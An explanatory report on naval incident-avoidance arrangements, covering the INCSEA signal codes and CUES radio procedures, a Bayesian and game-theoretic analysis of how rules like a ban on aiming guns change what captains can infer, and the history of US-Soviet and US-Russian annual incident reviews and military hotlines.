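Crews put YV1 in front of a supplementary signal to show that the groups that follow come from a local code. The International Code also has signals made of two letters and a digit, such as IN1, which requests a diver to clear a propeller, so without YV1 the receiver could look up the signal in the wrong table.

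### What captains can tell each other

The Navy lists the signals in roughly alphabetical order. Sorting them by purpose gives a better idea of what the two navies thought their captains would need.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| What I am doing | IR1: oceanographic work; PS2: hot pursuit; RU6: manoeuvring exercises, with danger inside the formation; UY10: testing guns |
| What I am about to do | RT7 and RT8: approach your starboard or port side to a stated distance; RU7: submerge; UY2: missile exercises; UY6: take on or transfer supplies under way |
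| What I cannot do | PJ1 and PJ2: turn to starboard or port; PJ3: steer normally; QF1: use my engines, which I have stopped |
| What I ask of you, or warn you about | MH1: do not cross ahead of me; SL2: give your course, speed and passing intention; QG5: you are in a declared danger zone |
| Whether you understood | ZL1: understood; ZL2: do you understand?; ZL3: received but not understood |
| Whether this is practice | ZF1: I intend to practise these signals with you; ZF2: practice complete |

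Several of these signals would have helped in May 1967. Sobolev, the Soviet captain who came in close for photographs, could have sent RT7-3 or RT8-3 to announce which side he would approach on and that he would stop at 300 metres. The Americans might still have blocked him, but they would have had a stated distance to compare with his track. MH1 is a politer version of the warning the Walker's officer sent before the second collision.

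Other signals report what a ship cannot do, because a ship with jammed steering may look just like one whose captain refuses to give way. Sending PJ3 to report the steering failure gives the other crew an innocent explanation and, more urgently, a reason to turn away themselves.

No signal in the table means "I am not hostile." A captain planning to attack could send such a signal as easily as anyone else, whereas the other crew can check a stated course or distance against what the ship then does. None of the signals gives a motive either. A crew can use RT7 to announce an approach, but not to say whether it wants to take photographs, annoy the other crew or do something else.

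UY10 comes closest to explaining conduct that might look hostile. It means "I am testing my gun systems," so a crew that sees gun mounts moving has a reason not to assume an attack. The ban on pointing guns at the other side still applies during an announced test.

Threats are easier to signal. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also prints a set of Russian warnings for foreign vessels in Russian waters, where INCSEA doesn't apply. The signal SNO means that a ship must leave immediately or face "a force of arms". Russian ships warn a submerged submarine by setting off two series of three explosions, after which it has ten minutes to surface. A crew that didn't recognise the pattern might well believe it was already under attack.

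### Flags, lights and radio

Ships in sight of each other by day can use flags, which stay up while the other crew looks up their meaning. But the flags are readable only if the wind spreads them and smoke doesn't hide them, and the full message YV1, UY1, 120 takes nine flags.

At night, or when the other crew cannot make out the flags, the U.S. Navy tells its ships to use a flashing light and supplement it by radio. The light flashes Morse code, for which the International Code gives a standard speed of forty letters a minute. At that speed, YV1, UY3, 2 takes about ten seconds, and the call, the identification and the receipts for each group add more time. Two destroyers approaching head-on at 30 knots each would get about 300 metres closer in ten seconds.

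Under the instruction, ships use radio with each other mainly as a backup, when visibility is poor or when a collision or other danger is imminent and a captain should try everything. Ships call each other on VHF channel 16 (156.8 MHz), the usual channel for calling and distress, or on 2182 kHz. Captains may also speak plain English when safety requires it.

Pilots have great difficulty identifying flags from the air, so the Navy marks thirteen signals for use by voice with aircraft. They include close approaches, flight operations, gunnery and missile exercises, and the three acknowledgement signals. The list includes gun tests but not missile tests, which seems odd, since a pilot has at least as much reason to worry about a moving missile launcher. Ships and aircraft make contact on 121.5 or 243 MHz and may then move to 130 or 278 MHz.

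### Warning an aircraft about gunnery

The 2008 instruction includes a sample exchange in which an American warship is about to hold a gunnery exercise to the east and a Russian aircraft is in the area.

1. The ship's operator calls "Russian Aircraft" three times, followed by "delta echo" and "U.S. Warship". Delta echo stands for DE, which means "from". These general names replace individual call signs, so neither crew has to identify the other's unit first.

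2. The Russian crew replies in the same form, calling "U.S. Warship" three times and identifying themselves as "Russian Aircraft". Each side now knows that the other can hear it.

3. The operator addresses the aircraft again and sends "Uniform Yankee Three Tack Two". A crew member finds UY3 in the supplementary table and 2 in the International Code's table of directions.

4. If the crew understands the warning, they answer "Zulu Lima One", or ZL1. If they heard it but could not make sense of it, they send ZL3, and the ship can repeat the message or explain it in English. If nobody answers, the operator can send ZL2 to ask for an acknowledgement.

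The sample omits YV1, which the same instruction requires before every supplementary signal sent by radio. The operator should have said "Yankee Victor One" before "Uniform Yankee Three Tack Two". He also pronounces the numbers as ordinary English words, while the International Code calls for "terrathree" and "bissotwo". A pilot would probably understand either form because each compound ends in the word aviators use. The missing prefix matters more because crews learn the procedure from examples like this one.

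ZL1 confirms only that the aircraft's crew understood the message. UY3 contains a request to keep clear, but the supplementary table has no signal for replying "I will" or "I refuse". The crew could answer in English or use the International Code's signals for yes and no. If they do neither, the ship's captain still has to watch where the aircraft goes before deciding whether to open fire.

A general call sign such as "Russian Aircraft" can also be ambiguous, because when two Russian aircraft are in the area, each crew may assume that the ship is calling the other.

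### Radio and plain words under CUES

CUES makes radio the preferred method because it is fast and efficient, according to version 1.0 as transcribed unofficially in English and Japanese in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019). Crews are to speak English unless they agree on another language. The sender names the unit it is calling, identifies itself after the words "this is", gives the text, and ends with "over" if it expects a reply or "out" if not.

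The code handles unfamiliar ships better than the American example does. A crew identifies its ship by nationality and by name, hull number or international call sign. A caller who doesn't know which ship or aircraft he is addressing says "unknown station" and adds details such as its position, course and speed, which should let the right one among several recognise itself.

| | INCSEA supplementary signals | CUES |
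|---|---|---|
| Main method between ships | Flags or flashing light, with radio as backup | Radio |
| Wording | Short code groups; plain English also allowed | English, with a selected vocabulary where possible |
| First call between ships | Channel 16 or 2182 kHz | Channel 16, then 2182 kHz |
| First call from ship to aircraft | 121.5 or 243 MHz | 121.5 or 243 MHz, then 3023 kHz or 123.45 MHz |
| After a ship reaches an aircraft | 130 or 278 MHz | 3023 kHz, with 5680 kHz in reserve, or another agreed frequency |
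| Aircraft | Thirteen signals marked for use by voice | Normally follow international aviation procedures instead of the signal groups |

The vocabulary mixes spoken phrases with coded groups. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Asia-Pacific navies sign agreement to improve communication*, "alpha" means divers are in the surrounding waters. The letter A means much the same in the International Code, so the navies seem to have built at least part of the list from signals their crews already knew. The symposium makes CUES available to its members through a website. In April 2014 gCaptain reported that the final version had not been released, but that Reuters had obtained a draft with a list of English terms.

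A listener has to know whether a phrase is code or ordinary speech. The word "desig", short for designation, can introduce information that he should take as spoken and not look up, which is roughly the opposite of what YV1 does.

CUES also borrows a method for sending an order before it is to be carried out. An operator says "execute to follow", then gives a manoeuvre such as "turn port 270" and repeats it. The receiving crew decodes the message but waits for a further order before turning. The pause prevents one ship from turning while another is still consulting the book. This suits ships that have agreed to manoeuvre together, but is less useful between rivals, because neither captain has authority to order the other to turn. INCSEA's table contains only statements, warnings, questions and requests.

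The letter T marks the time an action starts or ends. T2030 means the action begins at 20:30, and 2130T means it ends at 21:30. The combined form 2030T2130 gives the whole period. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time, so crews do not have to work out which local time the other ship is using.

Draft versions of CUES also called for navies to fire green, yellow and red flares in different situations, according to gCaptain. Flares work without a shared language or a working radio, but the crew that sees one has to know the colour code. CUES lists firing signal rockets towards another ship among the acts to avoid, except in distress.

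Sound signals can be ambiguous even for crews who know the rules. Under CUES, a ship that breaks down should sound at least six short blasts. Under the COLREGs, at least five short blasts mean that a crew is unsure of the other ship's intentions or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. Someone who hears six blasts could take them for either signal. CUES tries to remove the ambiguity by having the disabled ship also show two black balls by day or two red lights at night.

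CUES suggests that a captain may exchange positions and manoeuvring intentions after making contact, but doesn't require him to disclose anything. It also lists understanding the other ship's intentions as a factor in choosing a safe distance, so a captain who declines to share his plans gives the other ship a reason to stay further away.

### Practice and bystanders

Crews can rehearse the supplementary signals with the other navy, sending ZF1 to announce the practice and ZF2 to end it. Without these signals, a crew could mistake a training message about missile exercises for a real warning. Mistaking a real warning for part of the drill is more dangerous, so if a real hazard arises during practice, the sender would do well to send ZF2 before the warning or switch to plain English.

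American ships began practising CUES soon after the vote at Qingdao. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014) describes training that May. Troutman's *Blue Ridge Conducts CUES Training with JS Kunisaki* (2014) reports that the American flagship USS Blue Ridge practised with the Japanese ship Kunisaki in the South China Sea on 2 June. Practice between allies teaches crews the procedure, but it is an easy test because neither captain has much reason to suspect the other.

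The U.S. Navy permits the supplementary signals when ships from other countries are present, unless the risk of confusing those ships outweighs the benefit of signaling the Russians. Allied navies know about the arrangement, so American ships may also use the signals inside a NATO formation. But the allies' agreements with Russia have their own signal tables, which the Navy cautions may not match the American one.

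A merchant ship's officer is less likely to understand the signal. If he hears "Yankee Victor One, Uniform Yankee Three Tack Two" on channel 16, he learns that someone is using a local code, but he may not realize that shells are about to land to the east. He could look the signal up if he had the American edition of the International Code aboard. The warship's captain would be wiser to repeat the warning in plain English, especially if the merchant ship is in danger.

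### How messages go wrong

One missing digit can reverse an acknowledgement. ZL1 in the supplementary table means that the crew received and understood the signal, while plain ZL in the International Code means that they received it but did not understand it. The Navy therefore tells crews to use ZL1 and ZL3 and avoid plain ZL. If static hides the 1 in ZL1, the sender will probably repeat the message. It is worse if a confused crew sends plain ZL, because an officer expecting ZL1 might assume that he missed the digit and carry on as though they had understood.

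The table in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's 2020 edition makes that error more likely because it contains ZL1 and ZL2 but not ZL3. This may be a printing mistake, since the Navy had used ZL3 for years. A crew relying on that edition would have to use the ordinary ZL for "not understood" or explain in plain English.

A signal's meaning can also differ between editions. In the 2008 table, UY7 means that the sender is conducting amphibious training and that the other ship should keep clear of a hazard in a stated direction. The 2020 version mentions only the training. A captain with the newer table might send UY7 without a direction, and one with the older table would wonder where the danger was. In 2008, QS6 meant that the sender was proceeding on a stated course, while the 2020 version adds that he is heading for an anchorage.

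Silence is harder to interpret than a wrong answer because the other crew may have missed the signal, be looking it up, or have decided to ignore it. With ordinary International Code flags, the receiving ship raises an answering pennant halfway when its crew sees the signal and fully when they understand it. The 2008 instruction drops that pennant for the supplementary signals. Read strictly, the rule leaves a crew with no flag to show that they have seen a signal and are working it out, so for the first minute a crew carefully checking the table may look the same as one refusing to answer.

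## How an agreed rule changes what an act tells the other side

INCSEA forbids crews to aim weapons at another ship, and CUES discourages it. If crews comply, aimed guns become rare, and a captain who sees them has more reason to fear an attack. A rule can therefore spare captains hundreds of false alarms while making each remaining alarm more dangerous. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

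### Aimed guns before and after a ban

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that rival warships meet 10,000 times and that in 10 of these encounters one crew intends to attack. Hostile crews aim their guns beforehand in 90% of cases, and harmless crews in 10%. For a captain who sees guns swing towards him, Bayes' rule is:

P(attack, given aiming) = P(aiming, given attack) × P(attack) / P(aiming)

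Counting ships gives the same answer. Nine of the 10 hostile crews aim their guns, but so do 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of these 1,008 crews, nine attack, so the chance that a crew aiming its guns will attack is about 0.9%.

Now suppose that a ban cuts the share of harmless crews that aim to 0.1%, while hostile crews aim as often as before. About 10 harmless crews still aim, through carelessness or bravado.

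| | No ban | Ban that harmless crews mostly obey |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless crews that aim | 999 | about 10 |
| Hostile crews that aim | 9 | 9 |
| Total alarms | 1,008 | about 19 |
| Chance of attack if a crew aims | 0.9% | 47% |
| Chance of attack if a crew does not aim | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

The hostile crews behave the same way in both columns, but harmless crews aim less often after the ban. Hostile crews therefore aim nine times as often as harmless crews before the ban and 900 times as often after it.

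The 47% depends on the captain's estimate of how well others obey. If 1% of harmless crews still aim, there are about 109 alarms, and each means an 8% chance of attack. A captain who believed in near-perfect obedience would then overrate the danger almost sixfold. He may well be inclined to overrate it. *Robert Jervis* (Snyder, 2000) surveys the work of a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other. Jervis explored several biases, including a tendency to overestimate how far opponents intend the harm their actions cause. Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, argues that personal biases and organisational habits influence which signs of intent observers treat as credible. Two officers watching the same gun mount could therefore put quite different numbers into the formula.

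The judgment also depends on the captain's starting estimate. In a crisis, a captain might think that 100 encounters in 10,000 are hostile instead of 10. If the other ship aimed its guns despite the ban, the captain would then put the chance of attack at 90%. A crew that aimed its guns through carelessness would therefore be in most danger during a crisis, when both governments most need to avoid a mistake.

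### When the odds justify firing

A captain can make two errors. He can fire on a harmless ship, which is a false alarm, or hold his fire and let an attack succeed, which is a missed attack. If p is the chance of attack, waiting has an expected cost of p × C(missed attack), and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The two are equal at the threshold

p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed attack))

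and above it firing costs less on average. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attack costs 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. Without the ban, aimed guns mean a 0.9% chance of attack and the captain should wait. With it they mean 47% and he should fire, so a single breach by a careless crew could now draw fire.

If firing first always stops an attack, then without the ban, captains who follow this threshold never fire and all 10 attacks succeed. With the ban, they stop nine attacks but also fire on about 10 harmless crews. The total loss falls from 40 to 14, but on these numbers an agreement meant to prevent accidental fights causes about 10 where there were none before.

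The threshold for firing depends on how much harm each error would do. If a mistaken shot might start a nuclear war, a false alarm is worse than a missed attack. Swapping the harm assigned to the two errors raises the threshold to 80%, so the captain should hold his fire even at a 47% chance of hostile intent. Governments in effect set the threshold through their standing rules.

### Asking before firing

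A captain who has time can turn away or ask the other crew what they are doing, rather than just wait or shoot. Suppose he calls on the radio and, among crews that have aimed their guns, 80% of harmless ones and 20% of hostile ones give a plausible explanation. On average, about eight harmless crews and 1.8 hostile ones would then give one. A plausible explanation lowers the chance of attack from 47% to about 18%, just under the 20% threshold, so the captain should hold his fire.

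Silence now makes a crew seem more likely to attack. Two harmless crews fail to explain themselves, compared with 7.2 hostile ones, so the chance of attack after an unanswered call is about 78%. A harmless crew with a broken radio is therefore worse off than if nobody had called. The effect of silence depends on how often each kind of crew explains itself, not just the ratio between the two rates. If harmless crews explained themselves 40% of the time and hostile ones 10%, an answer would be just as reassuring, but silence would raise the chance of attack only to 57%.

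With the 80% and 20% rates, the radio call cuts the number of harmless crews who come under fire from about 10 to two, but lets nearly two more attacks succeed. The total harm falls only from 14 to about 13, so the case for asking first depends largely on how much a government minds firing on harmless crews.

A query also has to give the other crew a safe way to comply. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and coordination, pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes he will be safe if he stops (cited in Yoder, 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*). A captain who orders a crew to turn their guns away should make clear that he will not fire once they have. Otherwise a frightened crew may decide it is safer to shoot first.

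### An attacker who keeps the rules

The weakest assumption in the illustration is that 90% of hostile crews will still aim their guns before attacking. An attacker who knows the rule can answer every call politely and leave his guns at rest until he fires. If only 1% of hostile crews aim in advance, aimed guns again mean about a 1% chance of attack, because nearly all the crews who still aim are careless. Once fewer than about a quarter of hostile crews aim in advance, a breach no longer raises the chance of attack to the 20% threshold for firing.

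Good conduct is then very weak evidence that a crew is peaceful. Of the about 9,990 crews that keep their guns still, 9.9 are hostile on average. Seeing a crew behave correctly therefore lowers the captain's estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 0.099%.

Yoder describes the same difficulty between governments. A signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender, but a hostile state that is growing stronger gains by cooperating until it no longer needs to. Yoder argues that this is why American observers in the early 2000s found China's intentions so hard to judge. China had shown no significant wish to overturn the international order, but a China that wanted to overturn it would have had good reason to behave the same way. Yoder's argument concerns years of diplomacy and a captain may have minutes, but the same logic applies, because an attacker gives up little by keeping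 the rules until he breaks them.

A captain could reassure the other crew more convincingly by giving up part of his ability to attack, for instance by moving well out of range. But even an honest captain would then lose his view of the other ship. Yoder finds the same drawback in military restraint between states, which can leave a peaceful government more exposed to its other enemies, and concludes that peaceful aims are harder to show than a willingness to fight.

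The ban on aiming puts some attackers at a disadvantage. A crew whose gun mount takes several seconds to turn must either obey the rule and fire later, or aim early and warn the other side by breaking it. A crew whose missile launcher does not have to turn avoids this disadvantage, unless the rule also covers fire-control radar and its missiles need that radar.

### Why captains can believe signals that cost nothing

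A radio message takes almost no effort to send, but two captains have good reason to believe many of each other's messages, because neither wants a collision.

In his philosophical study *Convention* (1969), Lewis explained how people coordinate without anyone forcing them. The telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To resume a call, one person had to ring back while the other waited, so residents settled on a convention that the original caller would ring back. By Lewis's first definition, a regularity is a convention when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account and the work that followed it as arguably still the received view in philosophy, and stresses that a convention could always have been different.

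The naval signal codes fit this definition well. The two navies could have given UY1 the meaning of UY2 and nobody would have been worse off, provided that both tables agreed. The convention also does not depend on the officers who drew it up. Lewis imagines four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later, a man who never heard of the agreement still goes off in his own direction, because that way he has the ground to himself. A lieutenant born long after 1972 has a similar reason to use the table.

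Lewis also applied the idea to signals. *Communication and Representation* (2020) illustrates his model with Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who agreed on one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. The sexton would have faced no direct penalty for hanging the wrong number, but he had no reason to do it, since both men wanted to defeat the British. The model assumes this common interest, which rival captains only partly share.

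A ban on aiming guns fits the definition less well than a code does, because a captain who wants to harass the other side may prefer to aim his guns while theirs stay still. In an example from Lewis, some party guests want to dress like the majority but also want a few badly dressed people to sneer at. He says their way of dressing is not a genuine convention, because their interests conflict. He also argues that punishment makes little difference to a true convention such as driving on the right. But the ban may need something closer to punishment, since each side could gain by being the only one to break it.

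### Shared interest in avoiding collision

Lewis took much of his theory from Schelling, who placed situations on a scale from pure coordination to pure conflict. When two warships meet in fog, their captains are near the coordination end if they are choosing which side to pass on, and near the conflict end if one is planning a surprise attack. A captain can therefore believe one message from an officer on the other ship and doubt the next one from the same officer.

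In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for whether a listener should believe a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and is not bound by. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker an incentive to follow through. In their example, a woman tells a friend which restaurant she is going to. She wants company, so she has no reason to name the wrong place, and once she thinks he is on his way there, she wants to go there too.

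If neither captain wants a collision, the message "I will pass down your port side" satisfies both tests. A false announcement would bring the other ship into the sender's path. Once the other captain has made room on that side, the sender has good reason to pass there.

The promise "I will not attack you" is a poor signal of intent, because an attacker has at least as much reason as anyone to make it. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. A hunter who intends to hunt rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if she persuades the other to hunt stag, so Aumann held that her promise to hunt stag should carry no weight. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would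 help the hunters anyway. They may be right about hunters, but a captain who trusts a false promise can lose his ship.

Even honest talk can go wrong when both sides speak at once. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way, and they cite an experiment with a somewhat similar game in which one-way messages seemed to coordinate players much better than two-way ones. Where it is unclear who should decide, they think a rigid convention may work better than talk. Under the COLREGs, for example, two ships under power that meet head-on must both turn to starboard. Talk is more useful when the fixed rule does not suit the situation. In Schelling's example, people who had to meet in New York without having agreed on a place tended to choose Grand Central Station, but that would make little sense if they could phone each other and agree on somewhere nearer.

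Two captains can also settle into ignoring each other's messages. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the listener treats every message as noise, the speaker has no reason to choose his words carefully, and his messages then deserve no attention. Nothing in game theory rules this out, but they consider it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. A signal table can supply the shared language, but it can't remove a reason to lie.

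### When interests only partly agree

Most close encounters fall between a friendly passing and an attack. A captain on a photographic run wants to avoid a collision, but also wants the other crew to think he will stay further off than he intends. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this kind of communication, in which a sender knows something the receiver does not and their interests only partly agree. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

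Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a captain has decided how close to come, and that any distance from 0 to 1,000 metres is equally likely. He wants the other captain to expect him to stay 100 metres further away than he plans to. If he could name an exact figure, he would add 100 metres. The other captain would learn to subtract 100, so the first would start adding 200, and before long the figures would mean nothing.

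A captain can still believe two vague messages, "under 300 metres" and "over 300 metres". If he hears the first, he expects about 150 metres on average, and if he hears the second, about 650. Someone who plans to come within 250 metres would like the other captain to expect 350. He does better to tell the truth, because the 150 metres the other captain would then expect is closer to 350 than the 650 he would expect after a lie. If he wanted to mislead by 250 metres or more, the other captain could learn nothing from either message.

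Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that the equilibria they describe exist, and supplied a correct proof. The theorem still holds. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further assumptions, messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Rival navies should therefore find it easier to share information about the weather than about a submarine one of them is hunting.

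Captains can rely on actions as well as words. In a 1970 book, Jervis distinguished signals, which are easy to send, from indices, which Snyder describes as too demanding or too much a part of the actor's make-up to fake. A carrier's turn into the wind is close to an index of flight operations. But Jervis also studied how governments manipulate indices, and a carrier can turn into the wind without launching aircraft. Similarly, guns at rest are a poor index of peaceful intent because a hostile ship can leave its guns at rest too.

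### Checking a stated manoeuvre

The distances in the INCSEA signals come in steps of 100 metres, which is finer than partly opposed captains could manage in the example above. The difference arises because Crawford and Sobel's receiver has to act on the message before he can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with ones in which the receiver can verify what the sender discloses, so the sender may keep quiet but cannot lie. A stated manoeuvre falls between the two, because a captain can lie about it but the other crew will find out within minutes.

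Suppose a destroyer three kilometres from another ship announces that it will pass 600 metres behind that ship. At 20 knots the destroyer needs about five minutes to get there, and well before then the other crew's radar will show whether its course matches the message. If it does not, the other captain may still have time to turn, and he has learned not to believe the destroyer's next message.

Getting caught may matter to the liar's government too. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that messages between states can convey information even when sending them requires no sacrifice, because a threat may damage relations well beyond the issue at hand, which gives a state with little resolve a reason not to exaggerate. Trager writes about negotiation between states, but a false manoeuvre signal could do similar damage, since a navy that misuses the code endangers its own ships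 the next time they need the other side to believe them.

The check works best between ships, because an aircraft at 500 knots covers the same three kilometres in about 12 seconds. Even between ships, a radar plot can confirm only the manoeuvre, so an attacker can announce that he will pass 600 metres behind a carrier, do so, and open fire from there.

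## How incidents are reported, disputed and reviewed

A captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken INCSEA can do little on the spot except keep clear and record what happens. Anything more depends on whether his navy can later persuade the Russian navy. Suppose a Russian frigate in the Mediterranean points its gun towards an American destroyer for a minute, then sails away. The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction sets out the procedure for turning such an incident into a complaint.

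### From the bridge to the naval attaché

The destroyer first sends a short, urgent message called an OPREP-3 Navy Blue, or an OPREP-3 Pinnacle if the incident is of national interest. More messages follow as details come in, and the fleet commander adds an initial evaluation. Officers must not delay these messages to collect photographs and charts, because the Chief of Naval Operations, who heads the US Navy, may want to raise the incident quickly with the naval attaché at the Russian embassy. For that conversation, the Chief needs both ships' positions, courses and speeds, the range between them and the signals they exchanged.

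A detailed written report is due within 15 working days, though elsewhere the same instruction gives fleet commanders "15 days", which is almost a week less. The report includes a chronology that records whether each side acknowledged the other's signals, and a track chart that goes back far enough to show how the ships came to be where they were. If the report contradicts an earlier message, the crew has to explain why. The Navy recommends recording a spoken commentary during the encounter to help the crew get the times right afterwards.

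The Navy considers clear video by far the most convincing evidence. It wants part of the American ship in the foreground to give perspective, so close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are of limited use. A ship's wake is worth filming because it shows how the ship has been turning. To document an aimed gun, the Navy asks for video or a series of photographs showing how both the gun and the filming ship moved. A single photograph would prove little, since a gun that stays still on its mount still sweeps across the horizon when its ship turns.

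If the Russian navy accuses an American crew, that crew also has to report, and the fleet commander evaluates the accusation for the Chief of Naval Operations. Fleets keep their records until they learn the result of the next annual review, where the two navies go through both sides' complaints.

### Why these complaints are not protests

The Navy tells its officers that talks with the attaché "are not diplomatic protests and should not be characterized as such". The US government makes its protests through diplomatic channels. This separation probably makes it easier to admit fault, because a government accused in a diplomatic protest has its reputation to defend. An admiral who hears about the frigate's gun from another navy can question the captain, find that he was showing off and reprimand him, without his government conceding anything in public.

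Keeping the reviews private also helps. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, recalls that the American naval staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss at the reviews. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had violated the agreement and promise to punish him. Schoette thought this was unheard of in arms control talks.

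Diplomats attended, but naval officers led the delegations. They could judge from a track chart whether a manoeuvre was dangerous, and their own service could change the orders that had led to it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, who told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". Lehman had reason to praise an arrangement that his own department ran. His account is more credible because he also said that the Americans had changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained, and officials seldom volunteer such concessions unless they really made them.

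Nobody arbitrates these disputes, so *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) is misleading when it calls this an arbitration mechanism. If the Russian admirals watch the video and still insist that the gun was pointing elsewhere, the Americans can only raise the incident again the following year.

### The annual reviews

The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his officers not to posture or seek secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this as candour and spent the visit telling people how honest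 Weinel was.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strained the reviews. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. They complained to the Soviet naval attaché. After two more incidents, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, warned that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. His argument prevailed, and the delegation took its complaints to Moscow.

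The Americans cut back on hospitality. In 1979 they took their Soviet guests to New York and Newport, and in 1981 to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. But the talks themselves stayed cordial through 1983, though in 1980 the Soviet officers kept reminding the Americans that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The US Navy complained through INCSEA and, according to its Pacific Fleet commander, the harassment stopped. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets very conciliatory at the 1984 review. Captain Edward Melanson, another American delegate, thought the Soviet Navy valued the meetings because they set it apart from the other Soviet services. If he was right, the reviews gave Soviet admirals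 a reason of their own to limit incidents.

The 1985 review did not take place on time. On 24 March a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army. Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation, so Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger dropped the social events from the review, and the Soviets then refused to come. According to *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, a news agency report in the Los Angeles Times, the meeting had never missed its schedule before. Winkler later wrote that Weinberger postponed it until November. Press accounts from 1985 instead agree that the Soviets withdrew, although Weinberger provoked them into it. The Soviets had accepted reduced hospitality since 1980, so they may have objected more to the public rebuke than to losing the social events.

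After Russia annexed Crimea, the U.S. and Russian navies held no review in 2014. They had met in November 2013 and did not meet again until June 2015, in Naples, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes*. In 2016 Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Americans had used that year's review to tell the Russians that their aggressive manoeuvres were not helpful. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* places the 2016 meeting in Moscow on 8 June. Stars and Stripes (2016) places it in Naples, apparently confusing it with the 2015 meeting.

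Delegations met again in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019, but did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The U.S. Navy announced the latest review on public record, held in Moscow on 25 May 2021, in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later. Neither government appears to have announced another review or a formal suspension since. A secret meeting seems unlikely, because the Americans had made the earlier ones public.

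Some reviews of this kind have continued during the war. Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia, has its own incidents agreement with Moscow, and officers from the two countries discussed it there in December 2025. Interfax's *Норвегия планирует до конца года провести переговоры с Россией по безопасности на* (2026) reports that the Norwegian military planned another round for November or December 2026. Russian diplomats complained that these arrangements were not fully working and blamed NATO, but they still sent their experts to the talks.

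### Hotlines between militaries

Militaries need a line on which someone with authority will answer, because a commander who has to find out immediately whether the other side is attacking cannot wait for an annual review. Norway's armed forces speak to Russia's Northern Fleet every week, and the two sides' duty officers have a separate channel for emergencies. If the other side stops answering, officers find out sooner with weekly calls than with a telephone used only in crises.

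The United States and Russia agreed in February 2026 to restore high-level contact between their militaries. CBS News' *U.S. and Russia agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* dates the suspension to autumn 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, while Crane's *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks* dates it to shortly after the invasion. Before the agreement, General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US and NATO forces in Europe, already had authority to speak to the chief of the Russian general staff to avoid miscalculation.

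Such a call could stop a clash from spreading, but two generals are unlikely to use it to discuss whether a frigate's gun moved. If the navies no longer hold reviews, their captains may repeat the same dangerous pass for years without either command having a reason to call.

### The American and Chinese version

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) on 19 January 1998. The American negotiators kept "incidents at sea" out of its title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. Like INCSEA, the MMCA provides for private annual talks with alternating hosts, but it did not include a signal table. Redden and Saunders cite a description of it as "vaguer" than INCSEA, with no detailed rules of the road. They doubt that better rules would have prevented the incidents they studied, because China regarded American surveillance near its coast as illegal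 and harassed the ships and aircraft involved to discourage the United States from sending them.

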